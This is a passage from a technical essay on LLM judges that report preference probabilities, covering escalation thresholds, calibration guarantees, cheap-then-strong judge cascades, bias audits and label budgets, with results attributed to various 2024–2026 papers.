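A developer can also make the wrong decision by using majority confidence instead of the share. In the earlier example, where B gets 700 of 1,000 votes, the share is 0.70, which is below the 0.8 threshold, but the majority confidence is almost 1, which is above it. The developer should keep A if the cost depends on how many users are unhappy, but switch to B if it depends only on whether B would win a majority vote.

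### Paying for a second opinion

Often there is another option, which is to send the item to a person or a stronger judge. Brom and Weigang trace the idea of declining to decide when confidence is low to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Let q be the judge's confidence in its verdict, meaning the larger of p and 1 − p. Let E be the cost of a wrong verdict and R the cost of a review. Accepting the verdict has an expected cost of (1 − q)E. If the reviewer is always right, escalating costs R, so the developer should accept the verdict when

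$$q\ge 1-\frac{R}{E}$$

If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.9. If a review costs more than half as much as an error, the developer should never escalate, because q is never below 0.5.

Reviewers make mistakes, and if a reviewer is wrong with probability e, the threshold falls to 1 − R/E − e. For example, if e = 0.25 and an error is ten times as bad as a review, the threshold is 0.65 instead of 0.9.

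*UCCI* (2026) proves that, among rules that use only the judge's uncertainty, the cheapest way to reach a target accuracy is to send an item to a stronger model when the judge's calibrated error probability exceeds a threshold. The proof assumes that the stronger model is equally accurate on any items it receives, but items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 Astra was right on 94.4% of the items where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, but on only 75.0% of the rest. A developer who assumed GPT-6 Astra's overall accuracy of 90.0% on the items sent to it would overestimate the benefit of sending them.

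### Guarantees for the verdicts a developer accepts

Chow's rule requires a calibrated probability and a known penalty for error. A developer who lacks these can instead choose an acceptable error rate and use labelled pairs to find a threshold that meets it. The lowest threshold that does so often fails on new pairs, because it may have met the target on the labelled pairs by luck.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, allow for luck as follows:

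1. Start with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Among the labelled pairs that pass it, count how often the judge disagrees with the human majority.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the bound exceeds the acceptable rate.

The confidence measure comes from simulated annotators. The judge sees a few examples of one person's choices and then judges the new pair. It does this for up to five people, and the software averages the resulting probabilities. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger model, and if no model's confidence is high enough, the system abstains.

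*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a simpler confidence measure, the token probabilities averaged over both answer orders. It uses labelled pairs to choose the confidence threshold for accepting a verdict. With an acceptable error rate of 10%, each correct accepted verdict adds 0.1 to a threshold's total and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. *SCOPE* then uses the most permissive threshold with a total of at least 1.

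Both methods limit the error rate among accepted verdicts, but the guarantees differ:

| | *Trust or Escalate* | *SCOPE* |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | At least 90% of calibration sets give a threshold that meets the target | The target holds on average over calibration sets |
| Errors allowed among 100 accepted labelled pairs, for a 10% target | 5 | 9 |
| Assumption | Labelled and new pairs come independently from the same distribution | Labelled and new pairs are exchangeable, so their order carries no information |
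| Model access | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |

(The 90% in the first row is a setting that the developer can change.)

Jung and colleagues tested their method on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, using 500 labelled pairs for calibration and 1,000 random splits of the data. Their cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo met the target in 90.8% of splits and accepted a verdict on 55.7% of pairs. With GPT-4 Turbo alone, treating its confidence as the probability of agreement met the target in 42.0% of splits, and choosing the confidence threshold by the observed error rate met it in 47.5%.

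The cascade can cost more than a single GPT-4 call per pair. On chatbot answers with an 85% target, it cost 2.8 times as much with five simulated annotators. With one simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much and still accepted 60.9% of pairs.

Badshah and colleagues tested older open judges on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, leaving out ties. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B with a 10% error target:

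| Benchmark | Errors with no abstention | Confidence taken at face value: accepted | Errors | *SCOPE*: accepted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 24.5% | 80.9% | 18.4% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| RewardBench | 13.4% | 84.5% | 9.4% | 93.5% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 19.8% | 81.5% | 14.5% | 58.3% | 9.9% |

These error rates are averages over 1,000 splits, and they are so close to the limit that many individual thresholds probably exceeded it, which *SCOPE*'s guarantee allows. A developer who will calibrate only once may prefer the stricter guarantee.

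Neither guarantee covers subgroups. If one in seven accepted verdicts is on a coding question, a judge can meet a 90% target by being right on 95% of the other verdicts and only 60% of the coding ones. The guarantees also don't show how many users are unhappy, because they count only agreement with the preferred answer.

Both also depend on new pairs resembling the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots and tested on another, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. Brom and Weigang's results are less reassuring, though their task was to classify short user requests rather than compare answers. They set a threshold for Jev in English that should have given 95% accuracy among accepted decisions, but it met that target in only 8 of 51 other language and region settings. Typing errors also made it miss the target.

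### Using a cheap judge first

*JEV-as-a-Judge* is the largest test of escalation between current LLM judges. Li and colleagues compared Jev with fourteen other language models and two reward models. Jev cost 0.36% as much as GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive judge. How much accuracy a developer gives up for the lower price depends heavily on the task.

| What the judge had to assess | Jev's accuracy minus GPT-6's, in points |
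|---|---|
| Chat quality | +2.2 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | +2.0 |
| Facts, with the evidence supplied | −1.1 |
| Expert knowledge | −7.0 |
| Code | −12.9 |
| Mathematics | −14.3 |
| Logic puzzles | −27.6 |

Jev performs comparably when the answer is visible in the text, but worse when the judge has to work it out. Similarly, *Reasoning Is Not Free* finds that reasoning made judges much more accurate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, but did little for simpler evaluations and sometimes made them worse.

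To combine the two judges, Li and colleagues let Jev judge each pair in both orders and accepted its verdict if its average confidence reached a threshold. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing Jev's answer. For the first two rows below, they fixed the threshold at 0.9 in advance, using 96 labelled pairs. The last two rows come from a live test on new data, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. They chose each of these thresholds using 100 labelled pairs.

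| Test pairs | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o answers | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE correctness | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude answers | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

On the first JudgeBench set, combining Jev with GPT-6 kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy. On RewardBench, the combination was more accurate than GPT-6 alone, because the two judges make different mistakes and Jev makes most of its mistakes at low confidence. The savings shrink when Jev is less accurate, because a cheap judge saves money only on the items it gets right.

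These figures are based on an acceptable loss of accuracy rather than a price for errors, but the published results allow a rough calculation of the break-even price. With a threshold of 0.9, 1,106 of 4,850 judgments went to GPT-6, which got about 80 more of them right than Jev did. The extra fees came to about $12, or 15 cents per additional correct verdict. Sending the remaining 3,744 to GPT-6 would have tripled the bill without improving accuracy. So escalation at 0.9 is worthwhile if correcting an error is worth more than about 15 cents, which it usually is. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a better second judge than GPT-6. It was slightly more accurate on these items, and combining it with Jev reached 91.2% accuracy at 17% of GPT-6's cost.

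In simulations, choosing the threshold by observed accuracy on labelled pairs lowered accuracy by more than two points in 40% to 50% of cases. Using a lower confidence bound instead, as in the live test, cut this to about 5% of cases with 96 labels. A threshold can also work for one kind of item and fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench, led to a threshold of 0.7, which lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points.

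Judges make some errors with such high confidence that no reasonable threshold would catch them. Among pairs to which Jev gave a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 when the worse answer was written more elaborately, and on 7 of 136 when the two answers had the same style. On a set of general responses without reference material, Jev's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, and the other judges tested on that set were also near chance.

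In Subramanian's later study, Jev or a similar decision model judged first, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the stronger judge. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, escalating 17% of items to Opus matched its accuracy of 91.7%. On JudgeBench, escalating 60% gave 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. Subramanian also had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer per question for the decision models to check responses against. Eleven of fourteen decision models then scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench. This second method works only for questions with a correct answer.

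### When the second judge makes the same mistakes

The results are less encouraging for human ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks, including ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%.

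Escalation could therefore correct few errors. Starting with Jev and escalating to one of these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the best possible thresholds, chosen using the correct answers. More expensive models from the same companies did no better as the second judge.

Part of this may come from how errors are defined. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than people, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. A stronger model can't correct for a convention it hasn't been shown, but escalating to people or recalibrating the judge on human ratings could.

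### Two reasons for a report of 0.5

All these systems escalate when the judge's confidence is low. But a preference probability of 0.5 can mean that people are evenly divided, or that the judge can't predict what they prefer. Suppose a judge correctly predicts, with certainty, that exactly half of people prefer B on one pair. On another pair, it assigns equal probability to 10% or 90% of people preferring B. The best single probability to report is 0.5 for both pairs.

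| | Known even split | Share of 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty about one person's choice | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Part due to disagreement among people | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Part due to the judge's ignorance | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| Value of learning the true share | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row uses the costs from the start of this section. With a known even split, the developer should keep A, and more votes wouldn't change that. With the uncertain share, the developer should also keep A for now, but a survey has a 50% chance of revealing a share of 0.9, which would make switching worth 0.5. The survey is therefore worth up to 0.25.

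Chow's rule doesn't account for this difference because it assumes a reviewer can find the right answer. When people are evenly split on a pair, a single reviewer only adds one more opinion. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web and flags the item for a person only if it is still uncertain. That makes sense for factual questions, but a search can't settle whether a user should prefer the shorter of two good answers.

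Low confidence reflects human disagreement to some extent. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes per pair and measured the share that went to the most popular answer. It averaged 90.2% on pairs where their system gave a verdict and 81.5% on pairs where it abstained. By these figures, one person given an abstained pair would disagree with the majority nearly a fifth of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because small samples tend to overstate agreement in the population.

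### Separating disagreement from ignorance

Lail's statistical model tries to tell the two apart, so that a developer can collect human votes where they will teach the judge something. It treats the judge's prediction as if it were a certain number of votes, λ, and adds the real votes. If the judge predicts a share q̂ for B, and c of n people have chosen B, the new estimate is

$$m=\frac{\lambda\hat q+c}{\lambda+n}$$

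If a prediction of 0.5 counts as five votes and three of four people choose B, the estimate becomes (2.5 + 3)/9 = 0.61. For more than two options, Lail uses a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about the share of people who choose each option and updates in the same way.

The model learns λ from votes that the developer already has. It can set a different λ for each item, based on factors such as how much the judge's prediction changes when the prompt is reworded and how similar the item is to others that people have labelled. The total λ + n measures how much evidence supports the estimate. When the estimate is 0.5, a low total indicates ignorance and a high total indicates disagreement.

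Lail first tested this on the biased dice mentioned earlier, whose true probabilities are known. For each of the 500 dice, the model combined the judge's prediction from a written description with the results of zero to ten real rolls. Its estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. Its estimate of randomness, which stands in for disagreement here, correlated at 0.45 with the true randomness and −0.12 with the error. With more rolls, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of randomness barely changed. This is good evidence that the separation can work, but Lail's model was given the informativeness of each description as an input, and a developer may not have such a clear signal.

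The second test used 3,113 items from ChaosNLI. Lail gave the model between zero and ten labels for each item, then used several rules to choose 311 items for more labels. The score is the total reduction in error, measured by Manhattan distance, so higher is better.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Largest expected benefit from one more label | 12.7 |
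| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy in the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing items by entropy, which mixes disagreement with ignorance, did no better than choosing at random. Ranking by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well as ranking by estimated ignorance, and the difference of 0.7 is well within the margin of error. The expected benefit of one more label, which Lail had planned to use as the main measure, had an inconclusive advantage over entropy.

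The simple rule did well because the model gave all the judge's predictions about the same weight, equal to roughly five human labels each. The amount of evidence for an item then depended only on how many labels it already had. For an estimate of 0.5, the formula implies that one more label reduces the expected squared error about seven times as much on an item with no labels as on an item with ten. Showing that the model is better than counting labels would require items on which the judge's knowledge varies, with many human labels for each. Lail knows of no public dataset with both. Until there is one, a developer with a limited budget for human labels can start with the items that have the fewest.

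## Does a probability make a judge easier to audit?

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues argue that reporting probabilities makes a judge easier to audit, because it reveals disagreement that verdicts hide. An audit here means any check on how a judge behaves, whether its developer, a customer or an outside body carries it out. Auditors can already do a lot with verdicts. They can measure how often the judge agrees with people on each topic, how often the winner changes when the answers swap places, and which kinds of answer the judge favours. With probabilities, they can also test:

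- whether people choose B as often as the reports imply, on each topic and in each group of raters
- whether a new version of the judge gives different reports while naming the same winners
- whether the order, length or style of the answers moves the report by too little to change the winner

### Biases too small to change the winner

Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.85 that B is better when B comes second, but 0.55 when B comes first. The verdict is B in both orders, even though the probability differs by 0.30. A developer who switches to B only if the probability is above 0.8 would switch when B comes second but not when it comes first.

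Li and colleagues measure this effect with symmetry deviation. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and each time it reports the probability that the second response is better. In the original order B comes second, and after the swap A does. An unbiased judge's two reports add up to 1, so the deviation is

$$\Delta = p_{\text{orig}} + p_{\text{swap}} - 1$$

In the example, p_orig is 0.85 and p_swap is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so Δ is 0.30. A positive Δ means the judge leans towards the second response, and a negative Δ means it leans towards the first. The test needs no human labels, because the order of the responses shouldn't matter, whichever one people prefer.

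The table gives Li and colleagues' results for the judges described earlier. "Same winner" is the share of pairs for which the verdict stayed the same after the swap. The deviation is an average that ignores direction.

| Method | Gemma: same winner | Gemma: deviation | Qwen: same winner | Qwen: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written probability | 73% | 0.224 | 50% | 0.346 |
| Written probability after reasoning | 81% | 0.171 | 64% | 0.312 |
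| Token probabilities | 80% | 0.191 | 65% | 0.339 |
| Token probabilities, temperature scaling | 80% | 0.124 | 65% | 0.195 |
| Supervised training | 84% | 0.188 | 83% | 0.183 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier | 89% | 0.103 | 90% | 0.096 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic | 88% | 0.123 | 87% | 0.126 |

Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward did best on both measures. Even for the best judges, though, swapping the order of the answers changed the reported probability by about 0.10 on average and changed the preferred answer in about one pair in ten. Li and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that their training nearly eliminates position bias.

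Temperature scaling cut Gemma's deviation by a third without making its verdicts any more consistent. It pulls every report towards 0.5, which shrinks the effect of the answers' content along with the effect of their order. With a constant of 2, the reports of 0.85 and 0.55 become 0.70 and 0.52, and the deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.18. A judge that always reported 0.5 would have no deviation. Supervised training, unlike temperature scaling, made Gemma's verdicts more consistent but hardly changed the deviation. An auditor should therefore look at both the deviation and the share of verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped.

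Some of the deviation may also be chance. If a judge's reports vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1, two reports on the same pair will differ by about 0.11 on average, even without any position bias. Asking the judge twice with the responses in the same order gives a baseline for this chance variation.

### Finding the same biases with verdicts

A bias that is too small to change most verdicts can still change the close ones, so an auditor with enough verdicts can detect it. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, show how to do this with a regression. For pairwise comparisons, the log-odds that the first-listed system wins are

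$$\text{pair effect} + \text{grader effect} + \beta_{\text{grader}} \times \text{length difference}$$

If β is 0.4 per 100 tokens, an answer that is 100 tokens longer wins 60% of comparisons that would otherwise be even. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a positive β for the judge isn't a bias by itself. The method estimates β separately for the judge and for a human grader, and the gap between the two estimates is better evidence of bias.

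The same kind of regression can show whether graders disagree at random or because one consistently gives higher scores. In one example, agreement between people and judges looked very poor, but it rose substantially once Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's tendency to score high or low. All their data are simulated, so the examples explain the method but don't measure how biased real judges are. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a 2026 ICML paper, presents this kind of framework as a way to correct biases as well as detect them, again with simulated examples.

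Subramanian measured biases in real judges from the answers they chose. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 11.4% of Jev 1.14's verdicts on JudgeBench. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, Jev was 12.9 points less accurate when the more elaborate answer was the worse one than when it was the better one.

An auditor needs fewer pairs for this kind of test if the judge reports probabilities. Suppose that moving B to second place raises its reported probability by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across pairs, and that the reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 16 pairs, the average shift is twice its standard error. If the judge reports only verdicts, the same move changes the winner on about 9% of pairs, 7% in B's favour and 2% against, and the auditor needs about 140 pairs for the net effect to reach twice its standard error.

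### Calibration by topic and by group

Verdicts can look equally good on two topics when the probabilities behind them are not. For example:

| Topic | People who agree with the verdict | Average probability for the named winner |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 0.62 |
| Travel | 60% | 0.90 |

The judge's probabilities match people's preferences well on coding questions but overstate how much people agree on travel questions. A judge that reports only verdicts gives no estimate of the majority's size, so an auditor can't check whether it gets that size right.

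An auditor who knows each rater's group can also check whose preferences the judge's probabilities describe. Suppose the judge picks B on a set of pairs where 90% of specialists and 50% of beginners choose it. Verdicts alone would show that specialists agree with the judge more often than beginners do, but not whether the judge estimated that 90%, 70% or 50% of people would choose B.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats biases as calibration errors within groups of comparisons. To look for length bias, for instance, an auditor takes the comparisons where the first answer is longer, sorts them into bands by the judge's reported probability, and finds the largest gap in any band between the average report and the rate at which people choose the first answer. The auditor checks each band separately because a judge may favour long answers only when it is confident.

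The paper then corrects these errors using labelled comparisons and numerical summaries of the answers' text. The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta that wrote out its probabilities. The correction cut calibration error by a median of 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. It also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points across five datasets, since correcting a probability can move it across 0.5, which changes the verdict. Specifying which groups to protect reduced the errors further.

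The paper acknowledges that calibration errors within a group don't show what caused them. A judge could be overconfident about long answers because it favors length, or because long answers tend to cover harder questions. Swapping the order of the two answers is a cleaner test, since nothing else about the pair changes.

### Changes between versions

Suppose a provider updates a judge, and the old and new versions pick the same winner on 495 of 500 test pairs. Both versions will agree with people at almost the same rate. But if the average probability for the winner falls from 0.90 to 0.65, a developer who requires a probability of 0.8 to switch will start rejecting most of the switches that the old version supported.

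An auditor who saved the old probabilities can detect this change without human labels, but needs labels to find out which version is right. The auditor also needs to know how much the reports vary by chance. This variation is small for Jev, whose probability changed by 0.010 on average when Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Ranking*) repeated the same requests for 300 items.

### The dispute over Jev's calibration

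TypeSafe says Jev's probabilities are calibrated. Zhuang and colleagues tested this claim on search results. Professional assessors had graded each passage on a four-point scale for how well it answered a query, and the top two grades counted as relevant. Jev 1.13 received the same question and grade definitions as the assessors.

Only 66% of the items that Jev scored above 0.9 in the main test were relevant. Jev also reported 0 or 1 for 1,006 of the 2,786 items, and 158 of those reports were wrong. Jev rounds to two decimals, so a reported 0 means less than 0.005. The six other models in the study also overestimated how likely items were to be relevant.

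Zhuang and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds of each report with two fitted constants:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\text{logit}(p)+b)}}$$

The constant *a* does the same job as temperature scaling, and *b* moves all the reports up or down. For instance, a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 would turn 0.9 into 0.65 and 0.5 into 0.38. They fitted the constants on 2,257 items from a 2019 test set and kept them fixed. These are Jev's results:

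| Test items | Brier score, before | After | Calibration error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, 2021, new collection | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.211 | 0.100 |
| Four collections from other domains | 0.197 | 0.214 | 0.175 | 0.206 |

The correction removed much of the error on the same task but made the average Brier score slightly worse in other domains. This may be partly because the other collections defined relevance more loosely, counting any grade above the lowest as relevant.

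The wording of the question also affected Jev's Brier score, which worsened from 0.213 to 0.322 when Zhuang and colleagues replaced the assessors' question with a simpler two-option one. After a separate correction for each question, the scores were 0.147 and 0.156. An auditor should therefore test the exact prompt the developer uses and fit a separate correction for each prompt.

Search relevance is a different task from comparing two answers. The model scores one passage at a time, and the labels are expert grades rather than preferences. On pairwise benchmarks, as described earlier, Subramanian found a calibration error of only 0.019 for the later version, Jev 1.14. Other tests have mixed results:

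- *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found an error of 0.099 when Jev checked claims against documents. Jev was overconfident near the top of the scale but too pessimistic near the bottom. Of the claims to which it gave a probability of about 0.05, 29% were supported.
- *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated political science studies that involve classifying texts. Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna on all eight reading tasks, but not consistently better than Qwen3.8-27B.
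- *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found Jev well calibrated when it chose between named options and slightly underconfident on single yes-or-no questions. When it answered a separate yes-or-no question about each of 28 emotions, it said yes too often.

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. On items with a known target probability, Jev did well in its yes-or-no and score formats but worse when choosing between options. When the first option's target probability was at least one half, Jev tended to give it a very high probability. Both findings could be true if Jev's choice format reports something like confidence in the majority answer, which looks calibrated when each item has one right label and overconfident when the target is a share. This is a concern for anyone who wants preference shares, because the choice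 format is the natural one for comparing two answers.

### Calibrated on whose data?

Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no vendor can promise calibration in general, because calibration depends on the user's data as well as on the model. Suppose two companies give Jev the same input, asking whether users would prefer a short answer or a detailed one. Because the input is the same, Jev reports the same probability to both, say 0.7 for the detailed answer. If 85% of the first company's users and 50% of the second's prefer detail, that probability is wrong for both companies.

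The argument is weaker if each company describes its users in the prompt, because the inputs then differ. Subramanian's result also shows that Jev isn't always badly calibrated. But the argument is still a good reason not to rely on a calibration figure from someone else's data. Molas also cites a case in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads, which different data can't explain. Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrating them, and says a few hundred labelled examples can be enough.

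The labels also need checking. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues re-examined labels in HaluEval, a benchmark for spotting made-up content, and corrected the ones they could clearly settle. On a set of 240 answers, the corrections cut Jev's measured calibration error from 0.070 to 0.017, although its probabilities didn't change. Jev had a better Brier score and calibration error than GPT-6 Astra with the original labels, but worse ones with the corrected labels. Members of the research team made the corrections, which didn't cover a random sample of items, so they are better evidence that faulty labels can reverse a comparison than that GPT-6 Astra is better calibrated.

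### When the provider hides the probability

An auditor may be able to check calibration even if the provider returns only verdicts. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses logit bias, a setting that adds a number of the user's choice to a token's logit before the model picks its answer. If the auditor adds *c* to the logit of "B", the model answers "B" only when

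$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} > -c$$

With c = −1.39, the model answers "B" only if p is above 0.8. Each request tests one threshold on one item, and the method can estimate calibration error with a single request per item. It works only if the provider offers the setting. It would also be of little use when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the answer token's probability is then nearly always close to 0 or 1.

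### Looking inside the judge

Auditors with access to a judge's weights can examine its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text) as well as its reported probability. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 64 open-weight judges and reward models. For 50 of them, they left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that uses these activations to predict which answer people preferred.

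The table compares the average accuracy of the judges' verdicts, after combining both answer orders, with that of the probes. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths.

| Benchmark | Verdict | Probe | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 68% | 91% | 96% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 46% | 85% | 80% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 76% | 62% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62% | 63% | 59% |
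| JudgeBench | 55% | 55% | 52% |
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 56% | 49% |

The adversarial part of LLMBar consists of pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts on these pairs were worse than chance, yet a probe could predict the human label from their activations most of the time. Much of the probe's accuracy came from surface features, since picking the shorter answer also works well on these pairs. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe was still right on 69% of the pairs, compared with 51% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

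The probe's advantage almost disappears on benchmarks where length doesn't predict the label, such as JudgeBench. It also disappears when the judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric. The comparison also favours the probe, because the probe was trained on human labels from the same benchmark and the judge wasn't.

On LLMBar, the judges' own probabilities would have misled an auditor looking for errors. The margin between the two verdict options identified correct verdicts with an AUC of 0.43, where 0.5 is chance, so the judges were somewhat more confident when they were wrong. Confidence from the probe had an AUC 0.39 higher.

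With access to the weights, auditors can also test what causes a bias. Disabling a few of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, cut position bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling random heads cut it by about 3%. Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that finding information inside a judge doesn't prove that the judge used it. None of these tests is possible for judges available only through an API.

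### How many human labels an audit needs

A test of calibration can take many labels. To check whether people choose B about as often as a report of p implies, to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

independent labels on items with that report:

| Reported probability | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 380 |
| 0.6 | 370 |
| 0.7 | 320 |
| 0.9 | 140 |

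Measuring an agreement rate of about 80% for verdicts to within 0.05 takes some 250 labels. Checking probabilities to the same precision takes about that many for each band of probabilities. If the auditor treats 0.3 for B as 0.7 for A and divides the reports into five bands, a full check takes about 1,300 labels. Repeating the check for five topics takes about 6,400, and doing so for two groups of raters doubles that. Rare groups may never provide enough labels, and *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* acknowledges that their calibration errors are harder to estimate. Several labels from the same person or on the same question also give less information than the same number of independent labels.

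Proving that a judge is well calibrated everywhere takes thousands of labels, but many audits need fewer. A developer with one threshold can concentrate on labeling reports near it. Large errors also take fewer labels to detect. If a judge reports 0.95 and people agree only 66% of the time, as happened with Jev's highest scores in search, 30 labels will usually reveal the problem.

### Contesting a single judgment

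Someone whose answer lost may care more about whether the judge got their case wrong than about its average calibration. A report of 0.6 for B is hard to dispute, because one person choosing A doesn't contradict it. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* makes the related point that a calibrated model gives reliable estimates of average losses, but that calibration alone doesn't make it useful for deciding individual cases.

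If the reported probability means the share of people who prefer B, an auditor can check it by asking more people about the same pair. If only 5 of 20 randomly chosen people prefer B, a report of 0.6 is almost certainly wrong, since a true share of 0.6 would produce a result that low in about 2 of 1,000 such surveys. But few people who want to challenge a result can organize a survey. If the probability instead means the judge's confidence that most people prefer B, even a large survey of that pair can't refute it, because a judge that is 60% sure should be wrong 40% of the time.

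A verdict with written reasons is easier to contest than a probability alone. In the earlier example of the two haiku, the judge said both poems had the proper form, though one had only two lines. Anyone can point out that mistake without collecting votes, but the judge's reported probability of 0.60 includes no comparable claim to dispute.

Written reasons are also limited, because they may leave out what influenced the verdict. A judge that favours whichever answer comes second will still cite accuracy or clarity, and only swapping the answers will expose the bias. Correcting a false reason may also leave the verdict unchanged.

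These two kinds of evidence reveal different errors, so both are worth keeping. For each comparison, a record could hold the prompt, the judge's version, the probability in each order, the verdict and the reasons, with any human votes and the raters' groups added later. The record should also show whether the judge reasoned before giving its probability.

With that record, the person whose answer lost could challenge a false statement in the reasons. An auditor could check whether removing the false statement changes the probability, compare versions, apply a different threshold to old cases, and test calibration as votes come in. If many successful challenges concern verdicts with a probability above 0.9, the judge may be overconfident. But people mostly challenge results they dislike, so measuring how overconfident it is would still require votes on randomly chosen pairs.

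## Would a tie, an abstention or a set of acceptable answers be enough?

A judge can report more than a winner without giving a number from 0 to 1. It can call a tie, grade its verdict ("much better", "slightly better"), report that the evidence conflicts or is insufficient, list every acceptable answer, or give a range. The table shows what a judge would report for three pairs if its estimate of the preference share were accurate to within 0.05. An answer counts as acceptable if at least 10% of people prefer it.

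| Format | Share 0.50 | Share 0.65 | Share 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A or B | B | B |
| Verdict with a tie option | Tie | B or tie | B |
| Graded verdict | Even | Most prefer B | Nearly all prefer B |
| Verdict with a "people divide" option | Divided | Divided | B |
| Acceptable answers | A and B | A and B | B |
| Range | 0.45–0.55 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

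A single verdict is B whether the probability that B is preferred is 0.65 or 0.95. A tie option doesn't solve this, because the pair at 0.65 must still be labelled either a tie or a win for B. Labelling that pair "divided", or listing both answers as acceptable, doesn't show that B is ahead.

These losses affect win rates. Across the three pairs, people choose B 70% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, B's win rate is 83% when the judge calls a tie only at 0.50, and 67% when it also calls a tie at 0.65. If ties are left out, B's win rate is 100% in both cases. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compared such counting rules on votes from Chatbot Arena and found that leaving out ties makes systems look easier to tell apart than they are.

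### How many grades are enough?

"Slightly better" usually describes how much better one answer is, which is why one judge in an earlier example gave 0.60 to a haiku that every voter preferred. A developer who wants grades to describe what share of people prefer each answer has to define them that way, for instance from "nearly everyone prefers A" to "nearly everyone prefers B".

Grades defined by shares lose surprisingly little. If the true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and software reads each grade as the middle of its band, a band of width *w* adds an average squared error of w²/12:

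| Number of equal bands | Squared error added |
|---|---|
| 2 (a verdict, read as 0.25 or 0.75) | 0.021 |
| 3 (a verdict with a wide tie band) | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.001 |

By comparison, the best judge that Li and colleagues trained had a squared error of 0.076. Reporting five grades instead of a full probability would barely change the average error of a judge like that.

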